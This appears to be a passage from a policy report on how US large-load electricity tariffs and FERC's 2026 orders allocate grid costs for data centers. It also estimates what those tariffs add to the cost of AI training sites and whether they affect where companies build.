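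### Florida's data center law

In Florida, the dispute is over whether a utility must give large loads their own rate. In response to a state data center law, Duke Energy Florida proposed a large-load tariff without a new rate for those customers. It argued that the tariff's other provisions would protect existing customers from data center costs for now. At an August hearing, Walt Trierweiler, Florida's public counsel, who represents customers in rate cases, said the proposal "doesn't attempt to comply with the most basic provisions" of the law (DiGangi, 2026, *Duke Energy Florida asks to punt on rate for large load customers*).

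Duke's position has some practical merit. Before a large-load customer arrives, the utility can only guess at its load, location and equipment needs, so a rate set then may be too high or too low. In the meantime, a long contract, a minimum charge and an exit fee would cover the risk that the customer leaves.

But those terms protect against a different risk than a rate does. In the earlier example of pooled costs, a data center that kept to its contract still cost other customers $100 million a year, because supplying its power cost more than the pooled rate. Only a separate rate, or a direct charge for the new equipment, would have prevented that. Trierweiler therefore had the stronger argument on protection, whatever the statute turns out to require.

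A statute limits what a commission may accept. Without one, Florida's commission could have decided for itself that contract terms were enough, much as commissions elsewhere have approved special contracts in short orders. Because Florida has a statute, the public counsel can argue that a lenient decision would be unlawful and ask a court to overturn it.

Other states have taken different approaches. Utah's March 2025 law lets facilities that expect to reach 100 MW within five years look for their own supply if the utility Rocky Mountain Power finds that it cannot serve them without major upgrades. California's legislature directed the state's utility commission to investigate whether data centers shift costs to other customers and to publish its findings by 1 January 2027. New York's commission opened a proceeding on connection rules and cost allocation in February 2026.

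### FERC's orders of 18 June

Federal action began in October 2025, when the Department of Energy asked FERC to consider new national rules for connecting large loads to the transmission system. The department asserted that FERC had jurisdiction over these connections, which states had always handled.

FERC declined to write a single rule and instead issued six orders, one for each grid operator under its jurisdiction. In *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, Sorg and Paullin (2026) write that this was less than the Trump administration had wanted, but that the operators were now on a "short leash". The Department of Energy (2026) still welcomed the orders the same day and said they would help prevent unjust cost shifts.

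FERC issued the June orders under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets it replace a rate or rule that it finds unjust and unreasonable. It had not yet made that finding. It gave each operator 60 days to show why its existing rules were adequate or to propose new ones, and 30 days to report how it would secure enough generation for existing and new large loads. Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) stresses that the orders did not themselves change any tariff or prescribe any rule.

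FERC found that PJM's tariff does too little to limit cost shifting among transmission customers and, in particular, does not make clear who pays for network upgrades, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). These customers are mostly utilities and other suppliers that use the transmission network, so the order could protect Maryland's utilities from costs caused by Virginia's data centers. It leaves each state to protect households from costs caused by data centers served by the same utility.

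FERC told the operators to address five areas, including cost shifting and the speed of applications and studies. The other three dealt with data centers that have generation on site or nearby, or that can reduce their electricity use, so the orders as a whole lean toward having data centers supply themselves or accept interruption. The orders also reflect the administration's wish to connect data centers quickly, which may conflict with protecting other customers if the grid is short of power plants.

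FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, wrote that six separate orders would bring lasting reform faster than the alternative. American Action Forum, a policy research group, says orders confined to FERC's existing jurisdiction are also more likely to survive a legal challenge than a broad national rule. But the orders don't cover utilities outside the six regions, including most of those in the Southeast. According to McGuireWoods, FERC encouraged those utilities to file their own proposals, and it kept the national rulemaking open in case it needs to act there.

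Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to address its concerns (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

#### Data centers beside power plants

In December 2025, FERC found PJM's rules unjust and unreasonable because they lacked clear terms for co-located loads, which are data centers connected at the site of a power plant. Exelon and Constellation had disagreed about whether these arrangements shift costs to other customers or only deny them a saving.

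In a June 2026 order, FERC (2026) describes the services that PJM must offer. A supplier serving a co-located data center can choose ordinary network service, with a non-firm version available until PJM finishes the necessary upgrades. It can also reserve a fixed amount of firm service, called firm contract demand. National Law Review reports that FERC upheld most of the December decision after requests for reconsideration but rejected parts of PJM's plan for carrying it out.

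Fixed reservations are a compromise between the two companies' positions. Suppose a 500 MW data center beside a nuclear plant reserves 100 MW from the grid. At Atlantic City Electric's transmission rate, it would owe about $8.6 million a year for that reservation. It would owe about $43 million if it paid for its full load, as Exelon's comparison with ordinary service implies, and nothing if regulators treated it as off the grid. The $8.6 million charge is fair only if PJM can hold the data center to 100 MW when the nuclear plant shuts down. Otherwise, the grid has to be ready to supply all 500 MW.

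### Two decisions on 9 October

FERC ruled on PJM and Duke Energy Carolinas on the same day, and the two rulings together are the clearest indication so far of what it will accept.

PJM had proposed to let new large loads connect before there was enough generation for them, provided that during shortages it could curtail those without matching new capacity. Data centers that brought their own plants would get firm service, and the others would be interrupted first to protect existing customers.

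FERC rejected most of PJM's plan, including the interim service and the rules on bringing new capacity. According to Howland's summary, FERC found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory. The first objection follows from the states' control over retail service. The second probably concerns unequal treatment of similar customers. Two data centers and an older factory with equal loads put the same strain on the grid at the peak, but PJM would have curtailed only new loads that did not bring new generation.

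Cost causation is a good answer to the charge of discrimination, because a data center that arrives without new generation leaves the system short of power. But the same argument would apply to a new factory or housing development, and no grid operator has proposed to curtail those first. FERC would need a reason to single out customers by size and date of arrival. States are better placed to supply one because they already divide retail customers into classes.

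FERC had earlier rejected a simpler remedy. PJM's market monitor had asked FERC to establish that PJM could refuse large loads it could not serve reliably. FERC denied the complaint on 23 March because the monitor had not shown that PJM's rules were unlawful without that power. According to RTO Insider, FERC reasoned that PJM must identify a capacity shortage but is not required to solve it. FERC added that the monitor had raised "very important issues", but the denial gave no relief to customers who pay the higher capacity price.

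In the other October decision, FERC approved terms from Duke Energy Carolinas meant to protect its transmission customers from the costs of large loads. Some parties feared the terms would still allow cost shifts. Commissioner David Rosner called the protections "meaningful, if imperfect" and said consumer protections were inadequate nationwide, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*.

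FERC could approve terms that one of its own commissioners found inadequate because section 205 of the Federal Power Act requires a utility's proposal to be just and reasonable, not the best available. The approval is a partial success for the consumer advocates' view, since Duke now has more protections than before. It covers only the service that FERC regulates. If a data center buys its power from Duke at retail, North Carolina or South Carolina decides what it pays.

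### What the grid operators proposed in November

All six grid operators filed proposals between 13 and 19 November, according to the investment newsletter *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026). They filed under section 205, so FERC will judge most of the plans by the same lenient standard it applied to Duke. FERC normally has 60 days to act, which would mean decisions in January 2027, but it can pause that period by asking for more information.

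The grid operators' plans differ considerably, as the title *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) suggests. PJM mainly proposes a single one-year study of new loads and new generators. Howland reports that other operators concentrated on flexible loads, rules for data centers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs.

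PJM's joint study could reduce the total cost. If a new gas plant and a new data center connect near each other, the power travels a shorter distance, and the two together may need fewer upgrades than either would alone. Studying them separately would leave this out and might result in new lines for both.

A joint study also leaves open who pays for the remaining upgrades, because new power plants usually pay for theirs directly while new loads usually don't. Suppose the plant and the data center together need a $50 million upgrade. If PJM assigns it to the plant, the owner pays and will try to recover the money in the price of power. If PJM assigns it to the load, customers throughout the area may pay. The faster process doesn't protect other customers unless PJM also settles who pays.

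Two further filings concern equipment rather than rates. In November, NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, and PJM each sent FERC proposals on requirements for computational loads (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). One concern is that many data centers may switch to backup power at once, for example after a brief voltage drop, and leave the grid with far more generation than demand.

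Reliability rules can also determine who pays. If the rules require data centers to install equipment that lets them stay connected through a grid disturbance, the data centers bear the cost. Otherwise, the grid operator has to keep more reserves or build stronger lines, and usually recovers the cost from everyone who uses the system.

### The gap between state and federal authority

Authority is divided among regulators, which leaves some costs that none of them can assign to the data centers responsible. In Virginia, for example, a household's bill includes costs that the state controls fully, partly or hardly at all.

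| Cost on a Virginia household's bill | Who sets the total | What Virginia's commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dominion's own power plants | Virginia | Decide what Dominion may collect and divide it among classes |
| Connections for single data centers | FERC, through Dominion's transmission rate | Require the data center to pay part in advance |
| Regional lines shared across PJM | FERC, which approves how PJM divides the cost among utilities | Divide Dominion's share among its customers |
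| Capacity bought in PJM's auction | PJM, under rules that FERC approves | Divide Dominion's cost among its customers, but not change the price |

The last row is the hardest to deal with, because no state commission can undo an increase in the capacity price. FERC oversees the auction throughout PJM, but in October it held that PJM's attempt to link large loads to new capacity intruded on the states' authority.

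A state could impose the requirement itself, since it controls the terms of retail service, but it would get only a small part of the benefit. In the earlier hypothetical market, a new data center raised the capacity price, which cost existing customers $1 million a day. Suppose a state with 15 percent of the region's existing demand made that data center bring enough capacity to prevent the increase. The state's customers would save $150,000 a day, and customers in other states would save $850,000. The state would also risk losing the data center to a neighbor without such a rule. The state's customers would then pay the higher price anyway, and the neighbor would collect the tax revenue.

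FERC has more authority over the design of PJM's capacity auction than over the terms of retail service. PJM's market monitor favors a separate auction for data centers. That would change how PJM buys capacity, which is a wholesale matter, and could leave the states to decide how utilities bill those customers. The separate auction would still need the states' cooperation. If PJM charged Dominion more for capacity because of its data centers, and Virginia's commission spread that charge across all of Dominion's customers, households in Maryland would be better off and households in Virginia worse off.

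## What tariffs add to the cost of frontier compute

Dominion's GS-5, one of the strictest large-load tariffs in the country, would add 1 to 2 percent to the yearly cost of a large AI data center. The chips are so expensive that a noticeably higher power bill makes little difference to the total. The tariff matters more to a company deciding whether to commit to a site for 14 years, especially if it has to borrow most of the money.

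### The cost of a 1 GW data center

The research organization Epoch AI modeled a typical American AI data center owned by a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies. Its computing equipment can draw up to 1 gigawatt, and the site costs $8.5 billion a year.

Most of that cost comes from equipment the company buys once. The model turns each purchase into a yearly cost with a capital recovery factor:

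capital recovery factor = r × (1 + r)^n ÷ ((1 + r)^n − 1)

Here n is the equipment's life in years and r is the return investors require. The factor is 0.13 for buildings and 0.24 for servers and networking, so $1 billion of servers costs $240 million a year. A five-year life and a 6.4 percent return would give a factor of about 0.24. Servers make up 60 percent of the annual total, according to theCUBE Research's *The Fifth Pillar with a Hard Hat*, an analyst's commentary that discusses the model.

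The site's electricity use is:

1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours = 7.09 terawatt-hours a year

The 1.14 is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the site's total power use to that of its computing equipment, so cooling and electrical losses add 14 percent. The 0.71 is the equipment's average power use as a share of its maximum. For the price, Epoch AI averaged 2024 state industrial rates, weighted toward states with more data center projects, and got 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The yearly electricity bill is $591 million, or 7 percent of the total cost.

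An estimate for a single rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs gives a similar share. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the price of the rack at about $3 million, or $4.5 million with the data center around it. Operating it costs $190,000 a year, including $105,000 for electricity. With the recovery factors above, the total is about $1.1 million a year, of which electricity is 9.5 percent.

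The share depends heavily on how long the chips last. In the 1 GW model, the total is about $13 billion a year if computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven, so electricity's share ranges from 4.5 to 8.4 percent. Power has also become more expensive since 2024. The average industrial price was 9.64 cents in August 2026, 7.3 percent higher than a year earlier, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), a publication of the federal Energy Information Administration. At that price, the site would pay $684 million, or 8 percent of its total cost. (Prices tend to peak in summer, so the average for the year will probably be lower.)

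The model leaves out several costs that large-load tariffs can impose. It uses an average price per kilowatt-hour, with no separate demand charge, minimum charge, collateral or exit fee. It also assumes that the site takes all its power from the grid and that substations are the only utility equipment the company pays for. If the company also had to pay for a transmission line like the $550 million one for Meta's campus in Louisiana, that would add about $72 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the total, using the recovery factor for buildings.

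### Bills under five tariffs

In May 2026, E3 calculated what a hypothetical 25 MW data center would pay under five tariffs. The data center connects to high-voltage lines and has a load factor of 89 percent. Its average price is:

average price = demand charge ÷ (8,760 × load factor) + energy charge + riders

Under GS-5, for example, the demand charge averages $244 per kilowatt per year. A customer with a load factor of 89 percent uses 7,796 kilowatt-hours a year for each kilowatt of peak demand, so the demand charge adds 3.1 cents per kilowatt-hour.

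| Tariff | Demand charge per kW per year | Energy charge per kWh | Riders and other charges per kWh | Sum of the parts | Price in E3's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion GS-4 | $140 | 3.26¢ | 1.49¢ | 6.55¢ | 6.54¢ |
| Dominion GS-5 | $244 | 3.36¢ | 1.49¢ | 7.98¢ | 7.96¢ |
| Georgia Power | none | 9.43¢ | none | 9.43¢ | 9.43¢ |
| ComEd (Illinois) | $383 | 2.91¢ | 1.04¢ | 8.86¢ | 8.86¢ |
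| Oncor (Texas) | $44 | 6.67¢ | 0.92¢ | 8.15¢ | 5.44¢ |

E3 writes that ComEd's tariff produces the highest bill, but Georgia Power's price is more than half a cent higher in E3's figures. The summary price of 5.44 cents for Oncor cannot be right, because it is less than the energy charge alone. The components of Oncor's price add up to about 8.2 cents, which would make it slightly more expensive than GS-5 instead of the cheapest of the five.

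Some of these prices may not reflect what a gigawatt campus would pay. Georgia Power's energy charge falls as a customer uses more. ComEd's tariff includes charges for local distribution equipment that a data center on a high-voltage line may not need. Customers in Illinois and Texas buy their energy separately, so the comparison uses three-year average wholesale prices for those states.

The two Dominion rows show most directly what a large-load tariff costs. Moving from GS-4, the utility's existing rate for data centers, to GS-5 raises the price of power by 22 percent. For the 1 GW site, this adds $101 million a year, or 1.2 percent of the total cost.

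This figure assumes that the 1 GW site also has a load factor of 89 percent, and so a peak of about 909 MW. If the peak reached 1,140 MW, the site would owe the higher demand charge on more kilowatts, and the increase would be $126 million, or 1.5 percent. Ordinary use is unlikely to produce a much larger increase, because at that peak the site's load factor would be 71 percent, already slightly below the 75 percent at which GS-5 applies.

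Even at the GS-5 price, the site would pay less for electricity than the model assumes. The difference between the cheapest of the five, GS-4, and the most expensive, Georgia Power, is $205 million a year, or 2.4 percent of the total cost.

At least part of the rate increase from GS-4 to GS-5 corrects for low payments in the past. The Virginia State Corporation Commission cited a cost study in which customers who will move to GS-5 gave Dominion an overall return of 6.28 percent, the lowest of any class except outdoor lighting, and only 3.01 percent on transmission. Customers who will stay on GS-4 gave an overall return of 20.75 percent. These figures depend on how the study divided shared costs, and the commission has told Dominion to develop alternative methods. Utility Dive reported that the commission's later order on transmission costs also gives GS-4 customers a larger share, so the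 May comparison may already be out of date for Dominion.

### What it would take to add 10 percent

Electricity would have to cost about 12 cents more per kilowatt-hour to add 10 percent, or $850 million a year, to the cost of the 1 GW site. The price would then be about 20 cents, more than double the highest in the five-tariff comparison. It would also exceed the 18.16 cents that American homes paid on average in August 2026, according to EIA.

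An increase in chip prices can easily add 10 percent to the cost of the site. If servers are 60 percent of the total, a 17 percent increase in their price is enough. If computing equipment lasts only three years, the annual cost rises by about $4.5 billion, roughly 40 times the increase from GS-4 to GS-5.

The increase in capacity charges caused by new demand is the only grid cost discussed so far that is on that scale. Beer and colleagues' estimate for PJM's 2025/26 auction implies that each 100 MW of new demand added about $210 million a year to these charges. A data center with a peak of 909 MW that had to cover the whole increase it caused would pay about $1.9 billion a year, or 22 percent of its total cost. A realistic charge would probably be lower with PJM's price cap now in place. But AI companies can easily afford today's tariffs partly because the tariffs exclude this cost.

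### The power bill for one training run

Poleg, in *Frontier training power draw*, puts the largest training run to date at over 100 MW. A somewhat larger run, at 150 MW for 100 days, would use:

150 MW × 24 hours × 100 days = 360 gigawatt-hours

At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $29 million. The step from GS-4 to GS-5 would add about $5 million.

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is a real example of similar size. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips, used 310 gigawatt-hours and cost $490 million. The electricity estimate starts from the chip's maximum of 700 watts and multiplies it by 2.03 for other computing hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and losses. It then takes about three quarters of the result, because average power use during training is below the peak.

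Each hour on one chip therefore used about 1.26 kilowatt-hours, which cost 10 cents at a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting the chip for that hour costs about $2, so electricity is about 5 percent of the rental price. The GS-5 increase would add less than 2 cents. Epoch AI allowed for power prices of up to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, electricity would account for about 13 percent of the cost of training Grok 4.

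Other frontier runs may be smaller. Ostrovsky writes that training a recent frontier model takes around 10^26 operations. If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, such a run takes about 69 million chip-hours and uses $7 million of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The final run is only part of the computing that goes into a model. Ostrovsky gives estimates for three AI companies, including OpenAI, and final training runs account for less than a quarter of each company's spending on research and development compute. If the 150 MW run were a quarter of its project's computing, electricity for the whole project would cost $115 million. But experiments and failed runs also need chips, so electricity's share of the cost would stay about the same.

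Larger runs do not change electricity's share of the cost much either, because they also need far more chips. At the recent pace of one doubling a year, the 150 MW run would grow to 1,200 MW in three years, and its power bill would rise to $230 million. Electricity's share depends mainly on the price of chips per kilowatt they draw. If server prices fell by half and nothing else changed, electricity would make up about 10 percent of the cost of the 1 GW site instead of 7 percent.

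### Running, expanding and committing

How much a tariff matters depends on whether a company is running chips it already owns, adding a cluster, or committing to a new site. The same minimum demand charge can lower the cost of running existing chips or adding a cluster and raise the cost of committing to a new site.

#### Running chips already owned

Once a company has bought its chips, switching them off saves mainly electricity, which is a much larger share of the remaining costs than of the total. theCUBE Research cites an estimate that energy accounts for about 9 percent of the four-year cost of a Meta cluster with 24,576 GPUs, but 32 percent of its cash operating costs.

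An H100 that rents for $2 an hour brings in about $1.59 for each kilowatt-hour it uses, so a company with work for the chip would not turn it off to save 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The price of power matters more for old chips. If the rental price fell to 10 cents an hour, electricity at 8 cents would use up all the revenue, and the owner would probably retire the chip.

A minimum demand charge lowers the cost of running the chips for another hour. Suppose a site has a contract demand of 1,000 MW under GS-5 but draws only 500 MW. It still owes wires charges on 850 MW and generation charges on 600 MW. If the company starts up another 100 MW of equipment, its demand charges stay the same, and it pays only the energy charge and riders for the added power, about 4.85 cents per kilowatt-hour.

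GS-4 has no such minimum, so the extra 100 MW would also increase the demand charge. Running that equipment around the clock for a month would cost about $4.6 million under GS-4 and $3.5 million under GS-5, although GS-5 is the more expensive tariff overall. (The comparison treats all riders as charges per kilowatt-hour. Some may depend on demand instead.)

#### Adding a cluster

At the average cost in the 1 GW model, adding a cluster with 100 MW of computing equipment costs a company $850 million a year, including the chips and $59 million for electricity. If the company has to reserve more power for the cluster, the step from GS-4 to GS-5 adds $10 million to $13 million a year.

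If the site is still below its minimum charges, the new cluster adds nothing to the demand charge. Otherwise, its peak of about 91 MW would add $22 million a year, or 2.6 percent of the cluster's cost. The minimum therefore gives the company a reason to fill a site it has already committed to before reserving power elsewhere.

#### Committing to a site for 14 years

When a company signs the contract, it has to reserve power for future years without knowing how much it will need. It also has to plan for the site's peak, when cooling and losses are higher. Epoch AI estimates a PUE of 1.4 at peak operation, compared with the yearly average of 1.14 in the cost model. A site with 1 GW of computing equipment might therefore reserve as much as 1.4 GW.

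At the average GS-5 demand charge, 1,400 MW would cost $342 million a year. GS-5 has minimums of 60 percent for generation and 85 percent for wires, so the site would owe between $205 million and $290 million a year even if it used no power. During the ramp, the reserved amount follows the agreed schedule, according to E3. If the site adds 350 MW in each of the first four years, its minimum charges over the 14-year term total between $2.6 billion and $3.6 billion.

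A calculation by Bertolacini and colleagues supports this range. It gives an exit fee of $215 million for a 100 MW data center that never opens, which would scale to $3.0 billion for 1,400 MW.

If a set of chips lasts five years, the contract covers the current set and most of two later sets, which the company may never buy. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the company closes the site after year 5 and owes nine years of minimum charges. The expected exit fee is then between $370 million and $520 million, or about 1 percent of what the site costs over its first five years. This fee is not included in the price per kilowatt-hour, but it is about as large as the cost difference between GS-4 and GS-5. A company might still accept it to get power sooner, which Newkirk and colleagues find is worth more than a lower energy price.

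### Collateral and exit fees compared with the chips

For the same 1,400 MW, the collateral under GS-5 starts at $2.1 billion, or $630 million for a customer that qualifies for the full credit reduction. The chips cost much more than the collateral. A rack of 72 GPUs draws 132 kilowatts, according to theCUBE Research, and Epoch AI estimates that switches and other shared computing equipment add 14 percent to that power draw. One gigawatt of computing equipment therefore includes about 6,600 racks, which would cost about $20 billion at $3 million each.

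The Virginia State Corporation Commission requires Dominion to pay interest on any cash collateral it holds. The table assumes that a hyperscaler pays a bank 1 percent a year for a letter of credit, while a developer with weaker credit borrows cash for its collateral at 12 percent and earns 4 percent on it from Dominion.

| | Hyperscaler | Thinly financed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral at the start | $630 million | $2.1 billion |
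| Compared with the price of the racks | 3% | 11% |
| Cost of providing it in the first year | $6 million | $168 million |
| Share of the site's yearly cost | 0.1% | 2.0% |

For the weaker developer, providing the collateral costs more in the first year than moving from GS-4 to GS-5. The cost then falls as Dominion releases the collateral.

The exit fee is also manageable for a hyperscaler. If the company left after year 5, it would owe between $1.8 billion and $2.6 billion. By then the original chips would be near the end of their life, and staying would mean spending roughly $20 billion on new ones. A fee of about a tenth of that is unlikely to keep the company at a site it no longer wants. But cash is getting tighter even for hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their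 operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

Comparing the fees with the price of the chips understates the burden on many developers, because the tenant often owns the chips. If each rack costs $1.5 million, everything else costs about $10 billion. If lenders provide 80 percent of that, the developer puts in $2 billion of its own money, and posting the full collateral roughly doubles the amount it has to find. A developer with a 14-year power contract and a tenant on a five-year lease would be taking a serious risk, because the exit fee after year 5 could wipe out its whole investment.

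The developer will try to recover these costs through the rent, so the AI company may end up paying them. An AI company with strong credit can avoid much of the expense by guaranteeing the developer's power contract, but it then risks having to pay the exit fee.

The Tennessee Valley Authority's (TVA) nonrefundable capacity commitment charge falls more equally on the two kinds of company. For 1,400 MW, the charge is about $2.1 billion. Spread over 14 years at 7 percent, that is $240 million a year, or 2.8 percent of the cost of the 1 GW site. A hyperscaler would pay far more for TVA's charge than for providing collateral to Dominion, and about twice as much as it would for moving from GS-4 to GS-5.

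## Whether tariffs change where labs build training sites

Large-load tariffs have probably had little effect on where AI companies put their largest training sites. Developers chose most of these sites because they could get power there quickly, and several began construction before regulators approved most of today's tariffs. No clear public evidence shows that a large training campus has left a state because of a tariff, though a company that quietly ruled out a state would leave no record.

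### Where the largest campuses are

Epoch AI tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permits. In late November 2026, its *Data centers* covered 99, including 15 in Texas, seven in Ohio and seven in Virginia. The table shows four of the five largest, plus three campuses that should be among the largest once finished. The power figures are for computing equipment only, and cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent.

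| Campus and users | Computing power (planned) | Utility and terms | On-site power | Main attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceX, Anthropic) | 1,246 MW (1,531 MW in 2027) | None in May 2026 | All, from gas turbines | Power without waiting for a utility |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, Anthropic) | 1,037 MW (1,925 MW in 2028) | Indiana Michigan Power, at least 12 years plus ramp | Backup generators | Transmission lines, local support, tax exemptions |
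| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | 824 MW (complete) | ERCOT grid | 360 MW of gas turbines | Cheap wind power, direct grid connection |
| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio (Meta) | 676 MW (about 1,000 MW) | AEP Ohio | Unclear | Existing Meta campus |
| Fairwater, Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin (Microsoft) | Under 636 MW (2,263 MW in 2028) | We Energies | Unclear | Former Foxconn site |
| Hyperion, Richland Parish, Louisiana (Meta) | 0 (2,064 MW in 2029) | Entergy Louisiana, 15-year special contract | Utility gas plants next door | Large tract, new gas plants |
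| Project Jupiter, Doña Ana County, New Mexico (OpenAI) | 0 in April (1,750 MW in 2028) | Own microgrids | All, from fuel cells | No wait for a grid connection |

The ranking is approximate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so New Carlisle may still be larger than Colossus 2. TensorFeed's *AI infrastructure*, an aggregator and a weaker source, identifies the utilities for New Albany and Mount Pleasant.

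Two of the seven campuses get all their electricity from their own generators, so a large-load tariff does not apply to them unless they start buying grid power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven American sites, with more than 9 gigawatts of planned capacity, for Stargate, the $500 billion building program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Three of them, with 5.4 gigawatts, will also rely mainly on on-site power, but the Wisconsin and Michigan sites, with 2.7 gigawatts between them, will use the grid.

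Companies mostly cite power and land when they explain where they build. Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) cites a direct connection to the ERCOT grid and local wind power that often goes unused. Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advised Crusoe, also says that cheap wind power was a major factor in the choice. DataCenterNews reports that Amazon chose New Carlisle, Indiana, for its transmission lines and supportive local government. These explanations are partly publicity, and a company that chose a state for its weak exit fees would be unlikely to say so.

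### Why training has more freedom of location

A data center that answers users has to be close enough to respond quickly. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving bits instead of watts*, estimate the delay from the speed of light in fiber, with an allowance for cables that do not run straight:

delay in milliseconds = 0.010 × 1.2 × distance in kilometers + 5

If users can tolerate a delay of 100 milliseconds, a data center can be about 7,900 kilometers away from them. Someone in New York using a data center in Abilene, Texas, about 2,500 kilometers away, would wait about 35 milliseconds, which is hardly noticeable when a chatbot takes seconds to write an answer. Many AI services, like training, can therefore run far from their users, but those that control robots or other machines in real time cannot.

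Training has no such limit because no user is waiting. The University of Texas's Bureau of Economic Geology notes that training centers can often be built in remote areas with plenty of cheap electricity. Training can also tolerate less reliable power. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* suggests that Crusoe's gas turbines may have let OpenAI begin large training runs there before the full grid connection was ready.

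The chips in a single run, however, need fast links between them because they have to stay synchronized. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, OpenAI wanted each site to have 20 to 40 times the computing power of an ordinary 50 MW data center. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarizes a design for a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but Epoch's researchers expect developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. The size of the largest site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024.

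A training lab can consider almost any state, but few places can supply a gigawatt within two years, so the lab has less reason to compare tariffs.

Labs that rent computing can also leave a site much sooner than the company that owns it. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus sites through May 2029, and that either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Indiana Michigan Power's large-load customers, by contrast, commit for at least 12 years, but that commitment falls on the company that owns the site.

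### What siting studies predict

Two studies published in 2026 model where data centers will go, but neither measures how companies respond to tariff terms.

In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at Meta, used language models to search company reports, policy documents and news from 2015 to 2025 for new sites and the reasons for them. They then projected the electricity use of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple through 2030, using three growth rates for the number of sites. North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific region had more than 90 percent of the projected computing capacity, and fewer than ten states and countries had nearly two thirds of the electricity demand.

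Chen and colleagues compared regions by dividing data centers' projected electricity demand by total generating capacity. This index is close to 0.5 in Ireland, above 0.25 in Oregon, between 0.20 and 0.30 in Virginia, and below 0.10 in Texas. They treat anything above 0.25 as a sign that a region may need new transmission lines or extra supply when demand peaks.

The index helps explain why Texas attracts so many projects, but it does not measure how long a new site would wait for power. Texas has a low score, yet there have been so many requests for power there that the governor paused new connections in August. The study also fits cloud companies better than training labs. It lists Oregon as one of the main centers of demand, but none of the seven campuses in the table is there.

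Qu and colleagues asked where data centers should go if companies could build anywhere and send the work over fiber. They estimated construction costs in more than 4,000 regions, accounting for electricity, water, land, fiber connections and the cost of borrowing. They then used a model covering 149 countries to find the cheapest set of sites in 2030, with a penalty for any data center still waiting for power. They ran the model under 36 combinations of data center growth and climate policy.

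If companies stay near today's centers of demand and the energy system expands there, 10 to 15 percent of the world's data center capacity would still lack a connection in 2030. Moving the computation elsewhere would bring more than 95 percent of that delayed capacity online. The largest share of the relocated capacity, 45 to 47 percent, would come from the United States. Canada would receive 47 percent of the relocated capacity if growth is slow, but only 29 percent if it is fast, because good sites would become scarce.

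In the slow-growth case, construction costs $9.60 per watt of computing equipment, compared with $17.70 for data centers that stay put and generate their own power. That saves $8.1 billion on a 1-gigawatt site. Epoch AI's estimates for several campuses work out to about $38 billion per gigawatt including chips, so the saving is roughly a fifth of the total. Dominion's GS-5, by comparison, adds 1 to 2 percent to the yearly cost of a similar site.

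The size of the saving depends on comparing relocation with an expensive alternative. The model also leaves tax exemptions and long-term power contracts out of its cost formula and sets no limit on fiber capacity. The five largest sites that Epoch AI tracks are all in the United States, so companies evidently have reasons to stay that the model does not capture. They may, for instance, want to keep their chips under American law or near their existing staff and contractors.

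### Speed, taxes and neighbors

A fast connection is worth far more to a developer than a cheap tariff. At the $10 million to $12 million of annual revenue per megawatt cited earlier, a 1,000 MW site brings in $0.8 billion to $1 billion a month. Moving from GS-4 to GS-5 would cost that site $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion over a 14-year contract. Opening about two months sooner would bring in the same amount, though that amount is revenue, not profit.

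xAI's Memphis sites fit this calculation. Utilities told the company, now part of SpaceX, that power for its first large group of chips would take years. It brought in mobile gas generators and started the first Colossus site within four months. That site later got 300 MW from the grid. Colossus 2 had no grid power in May 2026 and ran on about 59 turbines totaling 1.3 GW.

On-site power also depends on gas and permits. Texas approved a 360 MW gas plant at Abilene six days after Crusoe applied, according to Cleanview, while New Mexico blocked a pipeline meant for Project Jupiter. Decisions like these can delay a project by months, which matters more to the developer than a one-cent difference in the price per kilowatt-hour.

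Tax exemptions can also be worth more than the difference between two tariffs. Data Center Frontier's *With Almost $14 Billion in Announced Spending, Data Centers Call Indiana Home* reports that Indiana exempts data center investments above $750 million from sales tax for up to 50 years. If the chips for a 1-gigawatt site cost $20 billion and the tax rate is 7 percent, the exemption saves $1.4 billion each time the company replaces them. Spread over five years, that is $280 million a year, more than twice what GS-5 adds to the power bill.

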